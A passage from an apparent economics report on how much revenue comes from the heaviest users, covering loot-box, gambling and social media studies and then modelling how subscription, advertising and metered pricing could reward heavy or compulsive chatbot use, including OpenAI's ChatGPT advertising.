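
a − g × (coins the player has to buy) + h × (1 if the player's last action was also to open a box, otherwise 0)

Here *a* is the direct appeal of opening a box, *g* is the dislike of paying, and *h* is the extra pull of opening another box straight after the last. The formula doesn't include the usefulness of the contents because that benefit comes later, when better characters help the player win. Amano and Simonov estimated *a*, *g* and *h* separately for the heaviest spenders and for everyone else by finding the values that best fitted each group's choices.

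For ordinary players, *a* was clearly negative, meaning they would rather not open a box unless it might contain something useful. For the heaviest spenders, *a* was close to zero and *h* was almost twice as large as for ordinary players.

The model can also estimate how much a player values the game in three situations: with boxes as they are (W), with boxes that never improve the player's characters (U), and with no boxes to open (N). The share of a loot box's value that does not come from its usefulness is:

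(U − N) / (W − N)

If W = 110, U = 109 and N = 100, this share would be 9/10, or 90%. Amano and Simonov call it the direct value and interpret it as the thrill of opening the box.

| Point in the game | Direct value, ordinary players | Direct value, heaviest spenders |
|---|---|---|
| All stages together | 10% | 97% |
| Stage 5 | 6% | 78% |
| Stage 50 | 93% | 96% |
| Final stage | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

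The top row exaggerates the difference between the two groups, because the heaviest spenders play more of the later stages, where boxes are of little use to anyone. By stage 50, ordinary players who are still playing also get almost all of a box's value from the thrill, since most already have good characters. But the two groups also differ greatly at stage 5, and the test based on lucky draws compares players at the same stage with similar collections.

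"Thrill" is also a broad label for everything that the usefulness of the contents does not explain, and it could include the pleasure of collecting characters. The model leaves out the game's special events, which people played more often than the main stages. Some of the heaviest spenders may have wanted better characters for those events.

When Amano and Simonov simulated removing *h*, the pull of opening one box after another, revenue fell by 91%. That pull may reflect compulsion, but a person who calmly buys a batch of coins and opens several boxes in one sitting would produce the same pattern.

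Another simulation suggests that the company could have taken more from its heaviest spenders. Cutting the chance of winning each stage by a tenth more than doubled revenue, almost entirely because the heaviest spenders bought more boxes. However, players completed 19% fewer attempts at stages because ordinary players gave up. Amano and Simonov suggest that the company held back because it needs ordinary players, who recommend the game to others and raise its position in app stores. A chatbot company with many free users might have a similar reason for restraint, but only if changes that appeal to its heaviest users put off the others.

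The heaviest spenders seem to have gained little from their largest outlays. In a simulation that capped each player's lifetime spending at $500, these players kept 99.9% of the benefit they got from opening boxes, while the company lost 13.5% of its revenue. Amano and Simonov warn against treating this as a measure of welfare because, in the model, anything that makes a person open a box counts as a benefit, including a failure of self-control.

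Amano and Simonov's study undermines the claim that the heaviest spenders buy loot boxes mainly to do better in the game. It can't show whether these players are harmed, because the researchers had no data on players' income, age or gambling and so couldn't tell a rich person who enjoys suspense from a person in debt who can't stop.

### Matching spending records with harm

Few researchers have been able to match recorded spending on games with a measure of harm. *Debtors at Play* (Gong, Levine and colleagues, 2024) came close, using a Chinese financial firm's data on more than 80,000 credit card applicants. The data showed how much and how often each applicant had paid for games in the 30 days before applying. Heavier spenders ran up card debt faster and were more likely to default on it. Differences in income, education and financial literacy did not explain these results.

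Gong and colleagues treat spending on games as a sign of impulsiveness, not as the cause of the debt, so the same people might have defaulted even if they had never played a game. The results count against the idea that heavy spenders are just people who can afford it. But they show a general relationship between spending and default, not one specific to the top 1% or 5% of spenders.

Petrovskaya and Zendle (2023), in *The relationship between psycho-environmental characteristics and wellbeing*, found no difference in wellbeing between players of certain mobile games designed to drive spending and players of games that make money in other ways. Few people in their sample had spent anything, however, so the result is reassuring about ordinary players but provides little evidence about the heaviest spenders.

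*Open Play*, which presents a dataset combining records of play with psychological measures, explains that researchers often receive detailed but fully anonymised logs from companies, with no survey data on players' mental health. People in the UK have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, describes a new service that will help them obtain these data and donate them to researchers, starting with social media and video games. This could get around companies' reluctance to share records, but it depends on volunteers, and people ashamed of their spending may be among the least likely to come forward.

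## What does social media show, where users pay with time instead of money?

Social media companies can profit from heavy users who never spend anything, because advertisers pay for their attention. Many people use social media more than they want to, but most of them are only mildly affected. The unwanted use is spread across this large group, whereas casinos depend heavily on a few gamblers.

### How minutes become revenue

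An app that carries advertising shows an ad every so often as a person scrolls. Its revenue from that person is roughly:

minutes of use × ads shown per minute × price per ad

*Should We Pay for Our Social Media/Messenger Applications?* cites an estimate that advertisers pay around $25 per thousand views, or 2.5 cents a view. At that price, an app that showed an ad every two minutes would earn 25 cents a day from someone who used it for 20 minutes a day and $2.25 from someone who used it for three hours. Typical amounts are probably much smaller. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned $39.63 per user in 2022, or about 11 cents a day, according to *On the Willingness to Pay for social media/messenger services*.

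Revenue doesn't rise in exact proportion to time spent, because advertisers also care whether people click and buy. A heavy user who ignores every ad may bring in less revenue than a light user who buys from them.

Heavy social media users may lose sleep or neglect work, but they get no bill for it, whereas heavy gamblers can see their losses on a card statement. Apps offer time limits, but *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), notes that people rarely use them, partly because the limits sit deep in settings menus. Fortune (2026) reports from a trial of several US states' claims against Meta that very few teenagers used an Instagram feature that prompts people to take a break after scrolling for a while.

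### How unequal is the time people spend?

The length of the day limits how much of the total time heavy users can account for. Social media users average more than two hours a day, according to the 2026 brief. Someone who scrolled for all sixteen waking hours would spend less than eight times the average, so the top 1% of users can't account for more than about 8% of the total. By contrast, the top 1% of British online slots players supplied 40.7% of revenue. Time on a single app could be more concentrated than time on social media as a whole, because the average for one app is lower.

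The platforms could calculate the exact distribution but publish little that reveals it. Meta has published average revenue per user, but an average doesn't show the difference between light and heavy users. Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026) quotes Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, as saying that Meta does not share survey results "in general". Outside researchers have mostly had to recruit volunteers and measure their use directly.

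### Separating habit from lack of self-control

Someone who spends three hours a day on social media may enjoy all of it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song wanted to know how much of people's use they would have avoided if they could have decided in advance. Their paper *Digital Addiction* (2021), which the American Economic Review published in 2022, breaks addiction down into two parts:

- **Habit formation:** using an app more now makes a person want to use it more later.
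- **Self-control problems:** a person uses an app more in the moment than they would have chosen beforehand.

Habit formation can be harmless, but it becomes a concern when people also have self-control problems, because each lapse makes the next one more likely.

The experiment ran from March to July 2020. Allcott and colleagues recruited American adults with Android phones through advertisements that did not mention phone use, and analysed 1,933 of them. An app on each phone recorded what was on the screen every five seconds. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so its figures for social media include some ordinary browsing. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps.

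To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks, up to $150. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. This temporary cut weakened the habit. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the people who had not been offered money, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes a day less.

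To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave 60% of participants, also chosen at random, a tool for setting their own daily limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Most people could get extra time when they reached a limit, but usually had to wait two to 20 minutes.

Of the people who received the tool, 89% set a limit low enough to restrict them at some point, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. A person with perfect self-control would have little use for it. The tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, though about half of that time moved to other apps on the phone.

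Allcott and colleagues then put a price on temptation. A payment of $2.50 an hour had cut use by 56 minutes a day, while the limits cut it by 24.3 minutes in their first three weeks. A charge that achieved the same cut as the limits would therefore be:

$2.50 × 24.3 / 56 = about $1.09 an hour

In the moment, participants acted as though an hour on the apps was worth $1.09 more to them than they would have said in advance.

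The long-run effect is larger, because giving in to temptation also builds habit. The rate at which the bonus's effect faded implies that each lasting extra minute of daily use creates enough habit to add another 0.49 minutes. If *E* is the total extra use that self-control problems cause in the long run:

E = 24.3 + 0.49 × E

E = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) = about 48 minutes a day

This is 31% of the participants' use, a less certain figure than the 16% reduction that the researchers observed directly. Under the model, the limits should have reduced use more over time as habits weakened, but their effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. The estimate may also be too low, because it assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely, and it rose when the researchers weighted their sample to resemble the US population. The participants were all adults, and the study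 took place early in the pandemic, when people were using their phones more.

If advertising revenue rose in proportion to time spent, self-control problems would account for about 31% of the revenue from these participants. This is close to the 29% to 37% of gambling spending that would disappear if problem gamblers spent only as much as other gamblers. But the unwanted time on social media comes from a much larger share of users than the under 5% of gamblers who were problem gamblers. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that 32% of participants lose more than an hour a day to self-control problems, and 22% lose less than ten minutes. The 32% accounted for at least half of the unwanted time.

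### How much do advertisers pay to reach minors?

No one outside the companies knows how much advertising revenue comes from compulsive users, but researchers have estimated how much comes from minors, another vulnerable group. In *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in revenue from U.S. youth*, Raffoul, Ward and colleagues (2023) combined surveys of how many people of each age used six platforms, estimates of how long they spent there, and a market-research firm's figures for each platform's US advertising revenue. They estimated that under-18s brought in nearly $11 billion in 2022, including more than $2 billion from children aged 12 or under. Minors' share of revenue ranged from 2% at Facebook to 41% at Snapchat, with 16% at Instagram and 35% at TikTok.

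These estimates assume that a minute of use earns the same amount whatever the user's age. Mosseri disputes this. He testified that Instagram makes less money from teenagers than from any other age group because they tend not to click on ads, according to CBS News. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified that teenagers account for less than 1% of the company's advertising revenue, according to Daily Journal. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 16% for Instagram, since it also covers Facebook and may be worldwide.

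Both men were defending Meta in court, so they had a reason to prefer low numbers. Still, teenagers have less money to spend than adults, so Raffoul and colleagues' assumption probably makes their total too high. The platforms do not publish their users' ages or their revenue by age, so outsiders cannot determine the true total.

Current revenue may also understate what a young user is worth. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* describes a 2018 internal presentation that found people who joined Facebook at 11 had nearly four times the long-term retention of those who joined at 20. Zuckerberg said the document had been misconstrued.

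### What Facebook's own researchers found

Facebook can do what few gambling or games researchers have managed, which is to match people's accounts of harm with records of what they did. Cheng, Burke and Davis (2019), in *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, surveyed 20,505 American users and compared their answers with the company's logs for the previous four weeks. To count as having "problematic use", a person had to report both of the following:

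- serious harm from Facebook, such as losing sleep "very often" or damage to relationships, work or school
- little or no control over the time they spent there, or strong worry about missing posts

By this definition, which is close to compulsive use, 3.1% of American Facebook users had problematic use. Users under 25 were almost twice as likely to have it as older users. People with problematic use spent 21.6% more time on Facebook than users of similar age, sex, number of friends and length of membership.

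If that gap holds for users in general, people with problematic use account for about 3.7% of time on Facebook, and total time would fall by less than 1% if they used it as much as everyone else. The true figures could be somewhat higher, because people with problematic use also had more friends on the site, and matching users by number of friends removes any extra use that goes with having more friends. Even with a much larger gap, Facebook would depend far less on this group than casinos do on problem gamblers.

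A later internal survey, leaked to the Wall Street Journal in 2021, found a much larger share. The Week's *Facebook negatively impacts sleep, work, relationships for about 1 in 8 users* puts it at 12.5% of users worldwide, or more than 360 million people. The share was about 10% in the United States and about 25% in India and the Philippines.

Much of the difference between the two American figures probably comes from how problematic use was defined. Raychoudhury (2021), Meta's head of research, explains in *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* that the later survey also asked whether people felt guilty about their use. Notes in Meta's *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021) add that questions such as how often people found it difficult to manage their time presumed they had that difficulty, which could inflate the estimate. Meta has an interest in playing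 the result down, but these objections are reasonable. If 10% of American users did have a problem and the same gap in time spent applied to them, they would account for about 12% of time on the site.

Court documents are better evidence of Meta's priorities than of how many people have a problem. Duffy's *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show* describes a 2018 proposal for a public audit of features such as autoplay and endlessly scrolling feeds. A planning document listed lost engagement as a possible downside. Meta never carried out the audit, though it says other research led to parental controls and safer default settings for teenagers. The documents Duffy describes don't establish that Meta dropped the audit for fear of losing engagement.

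The Express Tribune (2026) reports that jurors saw emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Meta's Mark Zuckerberg aimed for double-digit percentage increases in the time users spent. Zuckerberg testified that the company had since changed its approach.

### Is most heavy use simply enjoyed?

Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram for Meta, testified that people can't be clinically addicted to social media, according to AP's *Instagram chief says he does not believe people can get clinically addicted* (2026). The DSM-5, the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, recognises gambling disorder but has no equivalent for social media.

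Many people are also content with how much they use their phones, including 42% of those in the digital-addiction experiment. In Cheng and colleagues' study, even people with problematic use rated their time on Facebook as 9.1% more valuable than other users did. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse in the United States at about $20 billion a year, but cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion to its American users.

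Average effects on wellbeing are small too. A review by Our World in Data (2019) found that social media use predicts only small changes in wellbeing over time. In the experiment, people paid to cut their use saw their wellbeing rise by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, anxiety and depression did not clearly change. The time limits had an even smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

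The small average effects are a more serious objection than the dispute over diagnosis, but they don't rule out severe harm to a few people. If 3% of users lost a full standard deviation of wellbeing and nobody else was affected, the average would fall by only 0.03 standard deviations, probably too little for the experiment to detect.

Some evidence suggests that effects differ between people. Both the bonus and the limits improved a combined measure of wellbeing and addiction symptoms two to three times as much among participants who started with above-average addiction scores as among the others. But these participants made up half the sample, so the result can't show whether a much smaller group suffers serious harm.

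### What carries over to chatbots

Like social media users, people who spend all evening talking to a free chatbot with advertisements get no bill. A chatbot company could profit from unwanted use without depending on a small group of people in serious trouble. Mild overuse by a third of its customers might bring in more revenue than that group does, and the share of revenue from the heaviest users would not reveal it.

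Researchers could repeat the bonus-and-limits experiment with companion chatbots. Among people who talk for hours, it would separate those who want to from those who would rather talk less, without relying on a disputed diagnosis.

People also stay on social media partly because their friends are there, so leaving can mean missing out. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't depend on anyone else using the app, although a person may still become attached to the chatbot.

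The most important difference between social media and chatbots is cost. Users supply most of the posts in a social media feed, and showing one more costs the platform almost nothing, so nearly all the advertising revenue from an extra minute is profit. But an extra minute of chatbot conversation can cost more in inference than an advertiser will pay.

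## Which ways of charging for a chatbot reward heavier use?

Whether a chatbot company gains from an extra hour of conversation depends on how the company makes money. With metered pricing or advertising, heavier use raises profit as long as each extra message brings in more than it costs to answer. With a flat subscription, extra messages only add cost, but the company can still gain from users' attachment to the chatbot, because attached users may keep paying for longer.

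### Profit per user in a month

Suppose a user sends *u* messages a month and each one costs the company *c* in inference. The company's monthly profit from that user is:

| How the company charges | Monthly profit | Effect of one more message |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription at price *p* | p − cu | Profit falls by c |
| Advertising that earns *a* per message | (a − c)u | Profit rises if a is more than c |
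| Metered pricing at *m* per message | (m − c)u | Profit rises if m is more than c |

ChatGPT's Go plan charges a fixed price and shows advertisements, so its profit per user is p + (a − c)u, where p is the price, u is the amount of use, and a and c are the advertising revenue and the cost per unit of use. A free plan without advertisements loses cu per user.

The formulas leave out costs that stay the same however many messages a user sends, such as salaries and the training of new models. They also use the same cost for every message, although a message late in a long conversation usually costs more than an opening question because the model has to process the earlier part of the conversation to produce each new answer.

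Take an invented company that charges a flat $20 a month. One subscriber sends 300 messages a month and another sends 3,000.

| Inference cost per message | Profit from 300 messages | Profit from 3,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $17.00 | −$10.00 |
| 0.2 cents | $19.40 | $14.00 |

At either cost, the company makes less profit in a given month from the heavy user than from a lighter one, and it makes the most from someone who pays and never opens the app.

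### How long the user stays

A subscription lasts more than a month, and its length depends on churn. Suppose a subscriber has the same chance, *k*, of cancelling every month. The first month is certain. After it, there is a chance of 1 − k that the subscriber carries on, in which case they can expect to stay as long as a new subscriber would. If *L* is the expected length in months:

L = 1 + (1 − k)L

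L = 1/k

If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts ten months, and if 5% cancel, it lasts twenty. The company's average total profit from a subscriber is therefore (p − cu)/k, where p is the monthly price, c is the cost of serving one unit of use, u is the subscriber's monthly use, and k is the share of subscribers who cancel each month.

Now suppose that the heavy user is so attached to the chatbot that their churn is 5%, while the light user's is 10%. At 0.2 cents a message:

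- **Light user:** $19.40 × 10 months = $194
- **Heavy user:** $14 × 20 months = $280

The heavy user is now the more profitable customer. If each message cost the company 1 cent, the same attachment would hurt the company, because it would lose $10 a month on the heavy user for twenty months instead of ten. The heavy user becomes worth more than the light one once the cost falls below about 0.35 cents a message.

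The heavy user is worth more only because they stay longer. An equally attached user who sent only 300 messages a month would be worth $388. The company's ideal customers would say a brief goodnight to a companion chatbot every evening and never cancel. But the company may not be able to build that attachment without also increasing use, because a chatbot that remembers a person's life and answers warmly is both harder to leave and more tempting to talk to. At 0.2 cents a message, a customer whose use rises tenfold is still worth more if churn falls from 10% to below 7.2%.

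The halved churn in this example is an assumption. A programmer who relies on a chatbot for work may also be slow to cancel, without using it compulsively. And some compulsive users cancel often. The teenagers who wrote on Reddit that they kept quitting Character.AI and going back would appear in a company's records as repeated cancellations and new sign-ups. Only a company that compares cancellations with how people use the product can know whether compulsive users stay longer than others.

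### What happens when inference gets cheaper

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) note in *Monetizing Intelligence* that inference prices have fallen sharply for models at a given level of performance. If the cost per message falls far enough, heavy users on flat plans go from losing the company money to being its best customers, even if it changes neither its prices nor its product. A company's truthful statement that it loses money on its heaviest users may therefore be out of date two years later.

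The cost of an average message may fall more slowly than the price of a given level of performance, because companies can spend the savings on better answers. In Ji and colleagues' mathematical model of a chatbot company, cheaper computing leads the company to offer higher quality.

The saving is also likely to differ between kinds of heavy use. A programmer whose chatbot writes and tests code for hours will want the most capable model and use a lot of computing. A companion chatbot's replies are short, and many of its users may be happy with a smaller model. If so, companion users would become profitable on a flat plan before programmers do.

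### Caps, higher tiers and credits

Companies can avoid losses on heavy subscribers by capping usage, which limits how much any one person can cost. If the invented $20 plan allowed 1,000 messages a month and each message cost the company 1 cent, the company would make at least $10 from every subscriber.

Companies can charge heavy users more by selling higher-priced plans. In spring 2026, ChatGPT's Plus plan cost $20 a month and its Pro plan cost $200, according to Fastline Marketing Group. If the invented company's heavy user moved to a $200 plan and still sent 3,000 messages a month, the company would go from losing $10 a month on that user to making $170.

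With credits, users pay for each extra bit of use. If the company sold messages for 2 cents each and spent 1 cent answering each one, it would make a monthly profit of $3 from the light user and $30 from the heavy one.

A flat plan with a cap and paid extras combines flat and metered pricing, and its effect on a compulsive user depends on what happens at the cap. The cap makes the person stop for the night if nothing is for sale, but if the app offers more messages for $5, the company earns most from users who can't stop chatting.

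Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Zhong in which a company uses caps to sort customers by urgency. In billing records, a customer with a deadline the next morning may be hard to tell apart from one who is desperate to keep talking to a companion chatbot.

According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), people on the free plan can turn off advertisements in exchange for fewer daily messages. The formulas show why a company would want this trade: a free user who sees no advertisements brings in no direct revenue, so each message is a loss.

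### Selling to people who misjudge their own self-control

People choose a plan before they know how much they will use it, and many guess wrong. The analysis so far has left this out by assuming that each user sends a fixed number of messages. In *Contract Design and Self-Control*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) worked out what a profit-maximising company would sell to people who misjudge their future use.

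Their customers have the kind of self-control problem that Allcott and colleagues measured among social media users. They are also partly naive, meaning they know they have some weakness but underestimate it. The best contract for the company depends on whether customers' predictions are too high or too low.

- **Investment goods** have a cost now and a benefit later, like a visit to the gym. People overestimate how much they will use them. The company charges a high fixed fee and sets the price of each visit below what the visit costs it, since customers will make fewer visits than they expect.
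- **Leisure goods** have a benefit now and a cost later, like shopping on a credit card. People underestimate how much they will use them. The company makes it cheap to sign up and charges more than its costs each time the customer gives in.

For both, people underestimate how long they will put off cancelling, so the company gains from automatic renewal.

The same economists, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), tested part of this theory in *Overestimating Self-Control*, using attendance records for 7,978 members of three American health clubs. Members who chose a flat monthly fee paid more than $17 a visit on average, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass for $10 a visit. This pattern is what the theory predicts for people who overestimate their future willpower, though some members may have liked the freedom to come whenever they wanted.

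A chatbot can be an investment good or a leisure good. Someone who subscribes in January to learn Spanish is buying an investment good, and the company makes the most money from a flat plan if they give up in February and forget to cancel. A companion chatbot that keeps a person up all night is a leisure good, for which the theory predicts metered pricing.

Suppose someone expects to send a companion chatbot 300 messages a month but will actually send 1,500. One hypothetical app charges a flat $20 a month, and another charges $5 a month plus 2 cents a message. Both spend 0.2 cents a message on inference.

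| | Flat plan | Credits plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the user expects to pay | $20 | $11 |
| What the user pays | $20 | $35 |
| The company's profit | $17 | $32 |

The credits plan looks cheaper than the flat plan but ends up costing much more. Users who correctly predicted their own behaviour would choose the flat plan, so the extra profit from the credits plan comes from users who underestimate how much they will use the chatbot. People can also have a good reason to choose metered pricing. In DellaVigna and Malmendier's theory, people who know they lack self-control may want a high price per use because it restrains them.

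The theory assumes that people do not learn. Someone who gets a $35 bill three months in a row may switch plans, although small, frequent purchases of credits are easier to lose track of than a single monthly charge.

### Would a flat price make chatbots less addictive?

In DellaVigna and Malmendier's model, companies set prices for a product they can't change. In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model companies that choose how addictive to make their products. They define addictiveness as anything that makes a service worse overall but each further minute on it more tempting.

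One of their numerical examples shows how this works. Suppose a user who spends an amount of time *t* on a service with addictiveness *d* gets a benefit of 1 − e^(−(t − d)), and that the time itself is worth 0.5t to the user in other activities. The user keeps going until the benefit of a little more time equals its cost:

e^(−(t − d)) = 0.5

t = d + 0.69

At that point the benefit is 0.5, and the user's net gain is:

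0.5 − 0.5 × (d + 0.69) = 0.15 − 0.5d

If the service isn't addictive (*d* = 0), the user spends 0.69 units of time and gains 0.15. A company with no competitors that earns advertising revenue from every minute will raise *d* to about 0.31, where the user is barely willing to join. The user then spends 1 unit of time, 44% more, and gains nothing.

Competition can make services either less or more addictive. A user with several services to choose from can refuse the most addictive one, which discourages companies from making theirs too addictive. But if users have little time to spare, companies can only grow by taking time from each other, and a more addictive service takes a larger share. Ichihashi and Kim show that when time is scarce enough, competing companies make their services more addictive than a monopolist would. This could easily apply to companion chatbots that compete with each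 other and with social media for the few free hours in a user's evening.

When companies instead charge a price that does not depend on time spent, they set addictiveness to zero, because they gain nothing from extra minutes and can charge more for a better service. This result supports the common view that subscriptions are safer for users than advertising.

Two features of the model weaken that support. Its users decide once whether to join, and they foresee how addictive the service will be. Real subscribers decide every month whether to cancel, and by then they may already be attached. If addictiveness reduces churn, a company with a flat price has a reason to increase it, as the example of the $280 customer showed. And if people don't foresee their own attachment, addictiveness won't put them off joining.

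The model also leaves out the cost of generating responses. A company that earned less from advertisements than it paid for computing would want its users to spend less time on its chatbot. The pressure to make chatbots addictive could therefore be weaker than Ichihashi and Kim suggest, at least while computing is expensive.

Less addictive services aren't always better for users either. In a version of the model where people divide a fixed amount of time among two or more services, they are better off with free, addictive services than with paid ones that aren't addictive. This is partly because companies that charge users can capture much of the value of a better product.

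### The dispute over advertising in ChatGPT

Speaking at Harvard in May 2024 (Harvard Magazine, 2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ads "sort of somewhat fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company (Tubefilter, *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model*, 2026). By July 2025 his view had softened to "I'm not totally against ads", according to Digiday.

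OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free and Go plans. Money was probably a large part of the reason. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) cites internal documents, obtained by The Information, that projected a loss of $14 billion in 2026. By 21 October, the advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

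Advertising still brings in little per user. At the end of August, OpenAI put its advertising revenue at $1 billion a year, or at most about $1 a year for each weekly user. At 0.2 cents a message, that would pay for about 40 messages a month. The average is low partly because many users saw no advertisements, since they subscribed to a higher plan or lived in a country that didn't have them yet.

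#### What the promise covers

OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT does not mention the number of messages people send or how often they come back. Both can affect how many advertisements people see and click.

Some chatbot advertising now depends directly on how many messages users send. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was testing advertisements that fill the processing time between prompts. Each prompt that takes a while to answer is therefore another chance to show an advertisement. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows such advertisements appearing while ChatGPT generates an image.

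Other features make heavy use less valuable. OpenAI says that most campaigns either charge advertisers per click or aim for outcomes such as purchases. When advertisers pay per click, the revenue from an average message is:

a = advertisements per message × share of them clicked × price per click

If one message in five carried an advertisement, users clicked on 1% of those advertisements and advertisers paid $1 per click, then *a* would be 0.2 cents. These figures are invented, but the cost of inference could easily use up revenue that small. As on social media, a heavy user who ignores every advertisement may be worth less to the company than a light user who clicks.

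When the test began, OpenAI also said that it would not show advertisements near sensitive topics such as mental health, or in accounts that it predicts belong to someone under 18. As long as these rules hold, a lonely person's nightly conversations about depression cost OpenAI money and earn it no advertising revenue. The rules may change, because OpenAI described them as applying during the test and said it would expand "as safeguards mature".

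#### The critics

OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned on the day the test began. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that Hitzig had spent two years there working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. In a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", Hitzig accepted that models are expensive and that ads are not wrong in themselves.

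Hitzig's main worry was that advertising could manipulate people by exploiting what they have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, Hitzig does not trust OpenAI to keep its promises.

This concern is about *a* rather than *u* in the formula for advertising profit. A company that knows what a person is afraid of might earn more from the same number of messages, so it could exploit a vulnerable user without increasing their use of the chatbot. OpenAI says that advertisers cannot see people's conversations, but its own system uses them to choose advertisements. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model interprets what a user wants over several turns of a conversation.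 Longer conversations may therefore increase the value of advertisements as well as their number.

A more familiar criticism is that companies abandon their promises to meet revenue targets. PPC Land, a trade publication on advertising, argues that every platform funded by advertising eventually comes under pressure to show more ads and keep people on it longer. OpenAI's targets would create a lot of pressure. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports a goal of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. With today's 1.2 billion weekly users, $100 billion would be about $83 per user, more than twice what Meta earned per user in 2022. OpenAI could reach that target with more users or more valuable ads, but more messages would also help once *a* is greater than *c*.

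#### The case for advertising

In February 2026, after Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials about advertisements in chatbots, Altman argued that advertising lets people who can't afford a subscription use a better chatbot. He called Anthropic dishonest and said that it sold an expensive product to "rich people", according to AIChief.

Economic theory gives the argument some support. In Ji and colleagues' model, advertising can fund a useful service for people whom a subscription-only company would not serve. But people who pay for an ad-free plan do worse than they would without advertising, because the company makes its middle plans less attractive, which lets it charge more for the top one. Users can benefit most overall from a moderate limit on advertising, rather than a ban or no limit.

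*Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about quality. In its model, companies that rely on subscriptions choose the highest quality, those that rely only on advertising choose the lowest, and those that use both, as OpenAI does, fall in between. The model omits the possibility that better content attracts more attention and makes advertising more valuable, which is central to Ji and colleagues' model. Neither paper models compulsive use.

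In March 2026, OpenAI reported that users rarely dismissed advertisements and that showing them had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. These early results can't settle the dispute, because a person can trust a chatbot and still use it more than they want to.

Removing advertisements would not solve the whole problem either. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that the regret many people feel about their time online has a deeper cause than any one platform's incentives. Companies infer what people want from what they do, and people often do things they would rather not do. Even a subscription company that wanted to please its users could misjudge what they want in this way.

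### Rewards that don't appear on the user's bill

Heavy use can also benefit a company indirectly, for example if free users become subscribers. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* gives a reported figure of 35 million Plus or Pro subscribers among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025, or about 4%. If people who hit the free plan's limits are more likely to upgrade, the cost of serving heavy free users is partly a marketing expense.

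Conversations can also help a company train its next model, where its terms and the user's settings allow this. If each message were worth *s* as training data, monthly profit on a flat plan would be:

p − (c − s)u

If *s* were greater than *c*, the company would gain from extra messages even on a flat plan. This seems unlikely for most messages, since a person's thousandth conversation is usually less useful for training a model than their first. It is more plausible for companion chatbot companies, which need examples of long, emotional conversations and of what keeps users talking.

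User numbers help attract investors and advertisers. OpenAI opens its pitch for the new visual format by saying ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people each week. A weekly count does not reward very heavy use, because a person who asks for one recipe counts as much as the teenager with 89 hours of screen time. A company that reports daily users has more reason to make its chatbot a daily habit, and one that reports total messages or hours has a reason to increase them.

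A company's valuation can make even unprofitable subscribers worth keeping. Suppose investors value the invented company at 20 times its annual revenue. The subscriber who sends 3,000 messages a month at 1 cent each costs the company $120 a year more than they pay. But their $240 in annual fees adds $4,800 to its valuation, as long as investors believe inference will get cheaper or the company can raise its prices.

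## How concentrated are use and revenue at AI companies today?

A tiny share of customers supplies most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, and a few companion apps take most of the money people spend on such apps. Neither fact shows how much revenue comes from a chatbot's heaviest individual users, because business customers are companies and an app's revenue may come from a few big spenders or many small ones. The most detailed evidence here on individuals comes from the financial accounts of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company whose companion app earned more from advertising than from its users' payments.

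### Concentration among business customers

Ramp provides American businesses with corporate cards and bill payment, so it can see what they pay AI companies. According to its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, the top 1% of customers supply 80% of enterprise revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*, Kharazian calls this "a level of concentration risk unseen in any other software category we track". The headline leaves out the word "enterprise", so readers could mistake the figure for one covering everyone who pays for a chatbot.

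If 1% of customers supply 80% of revenue, the average firm in that 1% spends about 400 times as much as the average firm outside it. The top 1%'s share is about twice what it is in British online slots, but here large customers spend more because they serve more users. Cursor, whose software helps programmers write code, pays for a model's work whenever one of its customers uses that model. PYMNTS cites a report that Cursor and a similar tool, GitHub Copilot, supplied roughly $1.2 billion of Anthropic's revenue when that revenue reached $5 billion a year in 2025.

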